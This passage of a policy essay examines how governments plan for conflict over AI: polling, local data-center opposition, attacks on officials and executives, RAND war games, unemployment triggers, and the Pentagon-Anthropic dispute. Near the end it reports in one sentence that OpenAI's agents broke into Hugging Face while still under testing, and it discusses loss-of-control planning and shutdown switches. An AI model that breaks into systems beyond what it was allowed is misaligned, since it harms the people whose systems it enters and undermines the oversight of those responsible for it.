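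Because the paper came out during the financial crisis, some commentators took it as a sign that the Pentagon expected riots. The paper was one scholar's opinion and carried a notice saying so. It also exaggerated how new the problem was. Freier wrote that nobody had ever thoughtfully examined the military's role against domestic enemies, but War Plan White was an attempt, though a poor one, to plan for disorder across the whole country.

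A better criticism is that Freier treated upheaval at home almost entirely as something for the armed forces to contain. The paper covers who would restore order at length but has very little on what might persuade people to stop fighting. It also leaves technology off its list of the causes of upheaval. Freier did mention that a rival's technical advances could suddenly leave American forces powerless, but as an example of speculation so extreme that planning for it could become a distraction. Seventeen years later, Mitre and Predd put a very similar danger first on their list of the problems that AGI would pose.

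## Is anyone planning for conflict over AI itself?

By 2026 the United States had the kind of conflict over technology that Freier left out. Americans fought over AI in zoning meetings and election campaigns, and a few people used guns or firebombs. Nearly all of the conflict was lawful, and much of it was about electricity bills and noise. A government planning for it has to separate the lawful opposition, which needs a political response, from the violence, which is a matter for the police.

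### What Americans think of AI

In an October Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Few people thought either party would handle AI better, so it is hard to guess which politicians would lead a backlash.

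In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of all respondents, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, though people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. More Americans worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

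Answers also depend on the wording. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Slowing down is more popular than stopping. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad.

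The most important poll result for planners may be Quinnipiac's finding that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In an AI emergency, officials would rely heavily on those companies to explain what had gone wrong, and much of the public would not believe the explanation. None of these polls measured how many people would join a protest or excuse an attack.

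### Lawful opposition to data centers

People have acted on these views mostly by opposing data centers. In March, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community. Opponents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, which are the usual objections to any large industrial building.

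Local opponents of data centers often win. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes a February meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where more than 300 people tried to get into a room for 80. The council voted unanimously to drop a small data center less than two weeks after the project became public. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data center construction. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind.

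Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data center projects, reported in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The figure fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), although opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on one July weekend. These totals combine canceled and delayed projects. Data Center Watch sells its reports, so it benefits if the risk looks large, but the bans and votes are public records.

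By autumn, some governments were acting before any developer had arrived. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes officials using moratoriums to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Such a moratorium is a modest form of planning for conflict, because it lets people have the argument before construction, when compromise is easier for everyone.

### Violence and sabotage

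Violence over AI is rare, and most of the known American cases date from a few weeks in 2026. McCabe (2026) examined the record in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Washington research institute CSIS. The study centers on two attacks in April, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

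Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councilor Ron Gibson's home while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data center that Gibson supported and many residents opposed. Police had made no arrest by late October.

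Prosecutors say that on 10 April, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters with kerosene and threatened to burn the building and kill the people in it. A document he was carrying called for the murder of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a second attack on Altman's home in the same week.

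Both attacks McCabe examined fit CSIS's definition of terrorism, which requires an intent to kill and a political aim. Nobody died, though, and McCabe found no link between the attackers and no organization directing them. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group in New York, notes that many organizations critical of AI distanced themselves from the Altman attack and from violence in general.

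Some other cases are only loosely connected to AI. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports that the Justice Department listed data centers among the motives for a foiled plot against a martial arts event at the White House in June. According to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), an affidavit alleged that one suspect had been in touch with a group whose complaints included data centers using up local water. In Nepal, protesters burned a data center in Kathmandu in 2025, but The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it was not an AI facility, and corruption and unemployment had driven the protests.

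Europe has had more sabotage, and for longer. The ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, attributes at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011 to Germany's Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group (ICCT, 2026). In 2024 the group halted production for several days at Tesla's factory near Berlin, and Tesla said this cost it several hundred million euros. A few people who know which infrastructure to attack can evidently do more economic damage than a large protest, so planning for such attacks would fall more to power companies and their regulators than to riot police.

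Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that AI may be creating grievances that fit no familiar ideology. These grievances concern jobs and wealth, the power of governments and institutions, and personal and social life. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of cases, and no court had established the facts of the American cases when the study appeared.

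American officials have started writing threat assessments about "anti-tech extremism". The term appears in leaked documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, and state and local agencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of anti-tech extremists*. A New York office warned that the next five years of AI "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest". Such assessments help police identify threats, but they don't make anyone responsible for easing the dispute. They also seem to group several ideologies, policy complaints and online jokes into a single category.

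### Who plans for sudden job loss?

In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said they expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The Soufan Center suggested in 2025 that AI's perceived effect on jobs could contribute more to violence than its actual effect. If so, a government that waits for unemployment to rise before planning for conflict might start too late.

No national government appears to have published a contingency plan for rapid job loss from AI that sets a threshold and lists what officials would do once the economy crossed it. Several have set up research units. The White House's AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would study the labor market and develop scenarios. It also directed the department to use spare funds for rapid retraining. Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. These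 units could one day write a contingency plan, and officials will need their data to write one.

Some older schemes do have triggers, but legislators wrote them for recessions, foreign competition and factory closures:

| Scheme | Trigger | What workers get | Weakness in an AI shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Extended Benefits | A state's unemployment passes a set level and is well above that of recent years | Usually 13 more weeks of unemployment pay | Can miss the collapse of a single occupation |
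| US Trade Adjustment Assistance | The Labor Department finds that imports or a move abroad cost the jobs | Retraining and income support | Never covered automation, and lapsed in 2022 |
| German short-time pay | At least a third of a firm's staff lose more than a tenth of their pay | 60 to 67 percent of the lost net pay | Requires the loss of work to be temporary |
| German transfer pay | A firm cuts jobs permanently and moves the workers into a transfer company | The same rate for up to a year | Needs a separate agreement at each firm |

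If AI pushed unemployment in Texas from 4 to 6 percent, about 300,000 people would lose their jobs, but the rate would still be below 6.5 percent, the usual threshold for extended benefits in states that use the total unemployment rate. Most freelancers and most graduates who never found a first job would not qualify for ordinary unemployment pay. The German transfer scheme is the best fit because it is designed for workers whose old jobs are gone for good. It works well for a car plant with a strong works council, but much less well for thousands of small offices that each let one person go.

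A trigger tied to AI would require measuring AI's share of job losses. Since 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation, including AI, is a reason, and early news reports found that no company had said yes. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large employers report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department. Companies may not know why a job disappeared, so a trigger based on total job losses, like the one RAND's players wanted, would be easier to run than one that depends on the cause.

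Governments can also improvise, which is the best argument against writing detailed plans for job loss. In March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment pay two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, although some states took much longer to pay it. But the reason people had stopped working was obvious then, and most expected the jobs to come back. If AI caused job losses, economists would probably disagree for the first year about whether anything unusual was happening.

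### RAND's Societal Warfare games

Planners, mostly outside government, have paid more attention to protest and sabotage that a foreign government exploits. RAND ran seven Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026, in the same two-hour format as its other exercises. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that plays on Americans' anger about job losses from AI and fears about its safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players faced protests, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage at the same time, and struggled to work out who was responsible for each in time to act. Ordinary responses, such as diplomatic protests, economic penalties and cyber operations, seemed too slow or too weak.

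The players also found that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems under attack. The United States and its allies lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together. Above all, players thought the foreign messages worked because many Americans already distrusted the government and AI companies, so the messages did not have to be persuasive.

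Some of this fits real events. More than six months after the Indianapolis shooting, police had not arrested anyone, although the FBI was helping. If similar attacks hit several cities in a week, officials might well have to respond without knowing whether a foreign state, a domestic group or unconnected individuals were responsible. Players also thought low trust would make propaganda effective, and Quinnipiac's poll found low trust, but the players were judging a fictional public.

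Chinese operators have already tried something like the first stage. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington research group, summarizes an OpenAI report on covert networks that spread alarming stories about American data centers on Beijing's behalf. OpenAI described their target as "a legitimate debate about American AI" and banned accounts involved. OpenAI needs data centers, which gives it a motive to stress the foreign role, though its staff are well placed to see who misuses its products. Finding such a network doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind, and residents of New Brunswick had their own reason to object to a data center because they preferred a park.

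RAND paid for these games from its own funds, so the donors behind some of its other AI work had less influence here. But the scenario is biased in another way, because its designers had already decided that China was responsible. Officials who practice on it could learn to look for foreign involvement in protests. A better test would give every group the same events, caused by a Chinese campaign for half the groups and by purely domestic anger for the rest, and see whether players could tell the difference.

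### When officials treat opponents as suspects

Some officials have already made the mistake that such an exercise might encourage. In September 2026, *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reported that President Trump had called opposition to AI a conspiracy that led back to China. Around the same time, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, might have to notify the government or face prosecution. The warning named no particular protests, and Klippenstein is a sharp critic of the administration. But the main American law on foreign influence, from 1938, covers people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, so merely agreeing with a Chinese social media post about data centers does not make someone an agent.

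Police have also watched lawful critics of AI. Officers in the Philadelphia area have searched social media for posts against AI data centers, according to a document obtained by Sledge and Biddle (*Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, 2026). Boguslaw (*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have lobbied for critical infrastructure status and for more freedom to exchange information about Americans with federal agencies.

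Treating data centers as critical national infrastructure is defensible. Britain did so in 2024, mainly so that their owners could get government help after cyberattacks and power failures. Exchanging information about critics is harder to defend, because the companies would be helping police to watch people who want to restrict their business.

Political scientists use the term securitization for the wider process in which officials describe a political question as a threat to survival, then use measures the public would not accept for an ordinary dispute. War Plan White and Garden Plot both went wrong in this way by listing socialists or opponents of the draft alongside rioters. The Societal Warfare games carry a similar risk because they include public distrust of AI companies in a national security exercise.

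The case for some monitoring is still strong. A city councilor who expects gunfire after a zoning vote may vote differently or resign, which also damages democracy. Moreno-Gama's document listed names and addresses, so police could have warned people if they had seen it earlier. Police have a fair chance of finding someone like him if they look for explicit threats, weapons and lists of targets. Collecting every angry post about water use would give them far more to read, and most of the people they found would be planning only to attend a council meeting.

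Abrams recommends this narrower focus on signs of violent intent, along with substantive answers to the public's complaints. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told an audience at George Washington University that people harmed by technical progress have every right to help shape it, and that listening to them could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage criticized executives who treat regulation as a concession to extremists. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both warned against equating organized opposition to data centers with extremism. Their advice is hard to prove because nobody can count the attacks that a fair hearing prevented, but it has little downside and would be right even if it didn't reduce extremism.

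### Retraining, trust and credible promises

RAND's recommendations after the games go well beyond intelligence and policing. It urges the government to identify more quickly who is behind a campaign, give one official the lead when a campaign crosses state lines, and write playbooks with AI companies before a crisis. It also urges officials to treat public trust as a national security priority and build it by supporting retraining, community resilience, public understanding of AI, and credible safety commitments from the companies.

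These policies are sensible for other reasons, and justifying them on national security grounds may not help. A worker who loses a job to software needs the same help whether or not China is spreading rumors about layoffs. A campaign by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to raise trust in AI would probably lower it.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that people in Trade Adjustment Assistance earned less than similar workers four years later. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications went to stricter or more lenient officials, and found that the program raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Hyman's comparison is probably fairer, because workers who choose retraining often have worse prospects to begin with. But even successful retraining takes a year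 or two, and it has to lead to a job that AI won't soon take as well.

A safety commitment is credible if people can check it and the company would face consequences for breaking it. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Because trust in the companies' leaders is so low, an outside inspector would probably reassure people more than another promise from an executive.

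### Companies rehearse for a revolt

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a disaster, according to an Axios story of October 2026 republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

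AI executives had worried about conflict over AI for some time. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several had told the outlet a movement to ban AI might take off before the 2028 election, and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that large AI firms are also hiring counterterrorism experts for protection, and that SpaceX doubled its spending on Elon Musk's private security firm to $4 million in two years.

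The planning for a revolt seems to focus mainly on Congress. Executives assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the November elections and move quickly to restrict AI after a disaster. They saw no chance of new regulation before a disaster, but wanted to brief lawmakers early so that Congress would have their ideas at hand when it acted. They expected proposals ranging from a required off switch, which has some support in both parties and in the industry, to a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* adds that executives worry about freely downloadable models, which no company could withdraw.

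OpenAI said its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The story relies largely on unnamed insiders, and a company that predicts a catastrophe may hope to sell the defense against it. Businesses also normally prepare for new laws, as chemical makers and banks do.

Still, if the story is right, companies have rehearsed the politics of an AI disaster more thoroughly than any government is known to have. Members of Congress would want draft laws soon after an attack, and the drafts already written would come from the industry and its critics. Officials could prepare their own by asking agencies now which powers they would want and publishing the answers before a crisis.

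### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One safety commitment has already led to a serious conflict. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain threat to national security and barred it from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026). The ban also covered businesses that use its products. Anthropic sued in March, and the first court rulings conflicted.

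The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use software it buys for any lawful purpose, and that an unelected private company should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with ordinary data. On a related question, Birnbaum reports that a slight majority of the public opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 36 percent supported it.

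The two sides seem to have had no agreed way to handle the disagreement. The government took a measure that officials normally use against suppliers they suspect of sabotage or foreign control and applied it to an American company over contract terms. The military had reportedly already used Anthropic's models in operations in Venezuela and Iran, so the dispute also threatened to remove a tool that officers relied on.

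Planners who had prepared for this would have asked what to do if a company withdrew a model, changed it, or refused a new use. The branch plan that the military needs for switching off a faulty model would partly cover these cases if it included a second supplier. The contract should cover the rest. It could name someone to hear disputes and allow existing uses to continue until they decide. This clause would take away some of the Pentagon's freedom, but the Pentagon would know before an operation which uses the company had refused.

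## Why do governments plan more for war than for conflict over technology?

In early 2026 the Pentagon had detailed plans for several wars but apparently no agreed procedure for a dispute with Anthropic, whose models its officers were using. This imbalance has several possible causes, and some are easier to fix than others. If no official is responsible for such planning, a president can appoint one in a week, but the problem is much harder to fix if voters punish governments for preparing.

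### A technology has no army to count

Military planners usually start with an opponent. They estimate its forces, work out what it could do with them, and decide what they would need in response. The Pentagon's 1993 Bottom-Up Review sized the American military to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model opponents. These estimates can be badly wrong, but they give planners something to calculate with and correct. American analysts long believed the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, until Pentagon economists in the 1960s worked out that many were far below full strength.

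Planners don't strictly need an enemy. Northern Command wrote a plan for pandemics, and a 2017 draft that *The Nation* published in 2020 warned of shortages of masks and ventilators. Planners can estimate how many people a virus will infect and how many hospital beds those people will need. The Year 2000 problem had no enemy either, but it did have a long list of computer systems to repair. Having something to count seems to matter more than having an opponent. Planners had neither when they wrote War Plan White, so they invented a count of American radicals.

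Having an enemy doesn't guarantee good planning either. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends could take. They write about presidents' strategies more than military plans, so this is weak evidence about planning staffs.

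Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has and how much power its data centers draw, but they have much more trouble estimating what a new AI model can do or how many copies of it are running. This may be why Section 1535 of the US defense act calls for defensive options only against foreign adversaries.

### Nobody owns the problem

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 officials, researchers and company staff to the US Capitol to discuss AGI. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), concludes that the government "has yet to develop robust contingency plans" and that its efforts are fragmented. The report proposes a coordination hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Washington created after the September 11 attacks because the CIA and the FBI had each held pieces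 of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cohosted the event and helped pay for the report, so skeptics were probably underrepresented.

Cryptography is a useful comparison because specific agencies were responsible for dealing with a technological threat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption protecting most internet traffic. Nobody had such a machine, but NIST began selecting replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, and the White House set 2035 as a target for federal agencies to switch. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, the national cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint statement in December 2026 after new advances in cryptography, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a faster switch.

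Governments can plan decades ahead for a technology that does not yet exist. It helped that engineers could define the task as finding every system that used the old encryption and replacing it. That clarity may be why an agency was willing to take responsibility for the problem. Nobody can yet define the work of preparing for loss of control of AI as clearly.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give another reason why it is hard to find anyone responsible for this planning. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting an AI company may take only an order from the president. American government has so many points at which someone can block a decision that officials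 prefer the order. This explains fairly well why, in 2026, the White House produced executive orders, an accord and a task force within months but published no plan for the victims of an AI incident.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing votes in American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result, and controlled for disaster damage, national swings and the previous vote.

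Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and training, had no detectable effect. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris.

Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in total. Both estimates are uncertain. The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7 estimate, which is also an average over past projects, so the next project would probably prevent less damage per dollar. But even at the low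 end of that range, preparedness prevented more damage than it cost.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 percent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. Participants then rated imaginary governors running for reelection, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that voters had approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparation (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of similar referendums on all subjects.

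Both studies could be right. The researchers told survey participants what each governor had done. Real voters seldom hear about a flood that a levee prevented, so they may like prevention without connecting it to a politician. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. On the other hand, it is easy to support a hypothetical tax increase, and there were only 11 referendums, some held soon after a disaster.

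This dispute is less relevant to the comparison with war than it seems, because war plans win no votes either. Most voters never see them. Governments keep producing them because permanent staffs write them whoever is in office. Preparing for war also brings bases, contracts and jobs to particular districts, which resemble the direct payments that Healy and Malhotra found voters rewarding. Voters' habits may explain why governments prepare too little for floods, epidemics and AI, but not why they plan so much more for war.

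China offers a rough check on this explanation because its leaders face no competitive elections. As the explanation would predict, China has put AI on its national list of emergencies. But it has not made public who would take over from a company, so the absence of competitive elections evidently does not solve the whole problem.

### The political cost of planning for conflict among citizens

Politics can stop a government from planning and later force it to plan, as happened with Britain's departure from the European Union. Before the referendum of June 2016, ministers who were campaigning to stay told most departments not to prepare for a vote to leave. A House of Commons committee later called this gross negligence. A written plan would have been awkward for the ministers because it would have suggested that leaving was likely and manageable.

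By 2019 Britain had a set date for leaving the European Union, and leaving without an agreement had become a real possibility, so officials prepared a detailed plan called Operation Yellowhammer. Its assumptions included delays at ports, disrupted supplies of medicine, and protests and counterprotests that could take up a great deal of police time. The assumptions leaked in August, and Parliament forced the government to publish them in September. Ministers were embarrassed, but the political damage was bearable once the planning was unavoidable, and the government survived and won a large majority that December.

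Officials still have reason to fear the public's reaction to such plans, given the alarm over Rex 84 and Freier's paper. An administration that promotes AI as the source of future jobs and military strength would also find it hard to publish a plan for mass layoffs, because the plan would contradict its own policy. European officials had a similar problem in RAND's exercises, when they had to act against a company their government had backed.

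This explanation also accounts for why governments plan to contain riots but rarely plan to settle the disputes behind them. They can present riot control as protecting the public from criminals. To plan a settlement, they have to say in advance which citizens might have a legitimate grievance, and against whom.

### Do armed forces change only under pressure?

Military organizations are often slow to change their doctrine, and two American political scientists disagree about what makes them change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He expected armed forces to resist new methods, which threaten careers and budgets. He argued that change comes mainly when a worsening international situation alarms civilian leaders enough to intervene, sometimes with the help of a dissenting officer. The best example is British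 air defense. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defense, pushed it to give priority to fighters, which won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

Stephen Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that air force officers had been building Britain's air defenses long before Inskip intervened. He argued that civilians rarely know enough to redirect an armed service. In his account, peacetime change happens when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practice it. This takes about a generation, because the younger officers have to reach high rank. Rosen's examples include the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which Admiral William Moffett championed in the 1920s.

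The carrier case also offers some support for Posen. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for aviators, which gave them the career path that Rosen considers essential. Civilians may be most effective when they change who gets promoted and leave tactics to officers.

The public record on AI so far looks more like Posen's account. Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, and Hegseth, a civilian, ordered it to adopt commercial models quickly. There are also signs of Rosen's process, since in December 2025 the US Army created a career field for officers who specialize in AI, and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would add senior posts. But officers advance in these careers by using AI, and nobody yet earns promotion by planning for its failure.

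Slow changes in doctrine do not explain the missing plan well, though, because a contingency plan does not require a service to change how it fights. The secretary of defense can order one, and student officers wrote the zombie plan as a training exercise. Doctrine matters more to whether soldiers would have the training and equipment to carry out a plan.

### Perhaps the plans exist

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The US government did not declassify War Plan Red until 1974, long after anyone would have used it. If planners had a list of Chinese data centers to sabotage, outsiders might not learn of it for decades.

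There are a few indirect clues. Members of the armed services committees receive secret briefings, yet Congress still ordered a study of AGI, which suggests that they had not seen a satisfactory one. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy under President Trump, and a coauthor who did so under a different president wrote that the country "lacks a strong plan" against AI's dangers (Ball (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*). But former officials can describe only what they saw before they left, and advisers on AI policy would not normally see war plans.

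Governments can keep some plans secret much more easily than others. A few hundred people with clearances could carry out an attack on a foreign data center. A secret plan for mass layoffs or protests would be nearly useless, because it would depend on mayors, police chiefs, employers and benefit offices, who cannot follow instructions they have never seen. The lack of a published plan is therefore weak evidence that a government has no plan for military action abroad, but strong evidence that it has no workable plan for conflict at home.

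General emergency plans may also be good enough, especially since a special AI plan could go out of date before anyone rehearsed it. Australia's existing cyber plan fitted the Medicare breach, which gives this view some support. But no general plan settles who may order a shutdown, the question on which RAND's players got stuck.

### Perhaps AI will spread slowly enough

The most developed argument against special measures is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the products people build with them, the decision to use those products, and the slow reorganization of work around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to clearly raise measured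 productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

They argue that AI is following the same course. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Dangerous uses spread even more slowly, because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators step in. If this is right, legislatures, courts and unions will have years to adjust, as they did with earlier technologies, and a contingency plan for sudden mass unemployment would prepare for something that won't happen. The historian Lee Vinsel agrees about adoption, and in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) he describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

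Narayanan and Kapoor support preparing through early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. But they object to extraordinary measures that restrict companies before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They fear that powers a government takes for AI would become permanent and spread to later technologies.

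The argument is much stronger for jobs than for attacks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it for jobs but not for attacks, and in their reply Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, so a slow start does not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. It nevertheless accepts that some of Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be correct.

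In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. That premise became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis, that AI is a normal technology, is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

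### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several of these views make different predictions, and some of the evidence could arrive within a year or two.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planners need something to count | Plans appear first for dangers with clear quantities, such as attacks on data centers | A detailed plan for loss of control appears before anyone agrees how to measure it |
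| Nobody owns the problem | The Super Intelligence Force writes a plan soon after its first 120 days end in February 2027 | The Force reports on time and no plan follows |
| Voters do not reward preparation | Candidates who publicize their AI preparations gain nothing | They gain support, as the imaginary governors did |
| Planning for domestic conflict costs too much | New plans cover foreign attackers but leave out layoffs and protest | A government publishes a plan for AI job losses and pays little for it |
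| General plans are enough | Officials handle a surprise AI exercise with their existing plans | The exercise stalls over who can order a shutdown |
| AI will spread slowly | Harm grows roughly in step with everyday use | Serious harm keeps coming from systems that few people use |

For accidents and loss of control, the best explanation at present is that no department is clearly responsible for the problem and there is no agreed way to measure it. Each gap makes the other worse, because departments are reluctant to take on a danger they cannot measure, and nobody has the job of measuring it. The cryptography case suggests that this can change once engineers can describe the work. For layoffs and protest, a better explanation is that planning for them is politically damaging. Officials already have unemployment figures and a labor department to do the planning, so the main obstacle cannot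 be a lack of data or of a responsible department.

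## How can planners prepare for what they cannot predict?

Planners who use a risk register can rank dangers by multiplying likelihood by impact, then prepare for those near the top. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people kills an average of ten people a year, the same as an accident that kills 100 people about once a decade. Ranking suits floods because hydrologists have long records of river levels and can defend their estimates to the taxpayers who fund flood walls.

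Ranking risks by expected harm works badly for advanced AI. Suppose experts agreed that a certain AI accident would kill 10,000 people, but their estimates of its probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year. The average toll would then range from one death every ten years to 100 deaths a year, which could put the accident at either end of the list. If a risk register records only one estimate, the accident's rank will mostly depend on which expert the officials asked.

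The alternative is planning under deep uncertainty, in which planners collect many different futures instead of starting from how likely each one is. They work out what the government would need to be able to do in each future and favor the abilities that help in most of them. Mengesha and colleagues have tried to do this for AI, using methods that defense analysts and water engineers developed over several decades.

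### Where the method came from

Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of work at RAND, distinguishes deep uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. Under ordinary uncertainty, people can calculate the odds, as a poker player can for the next card. Under deep uncertainty, they lack a model they trust, the probabilities, or an agreed way to value the outcomes. Loss of control of an AI system probably involves all three problems. On the last, experts would disagree about how much economic damage to accept to stop a system that has not yet hurt anyone.

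The method grew partly out of frustration with military computer models. In April 1982, while a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged their combat-modeling colleagues to predict the coming war. The modelers had weeks to do it and knew each side's forces, but they declined, saying their models offered insight rather than prediction. RAND researchers later found a better use for such models by running them many times with different assumptions to see where a plan failed.

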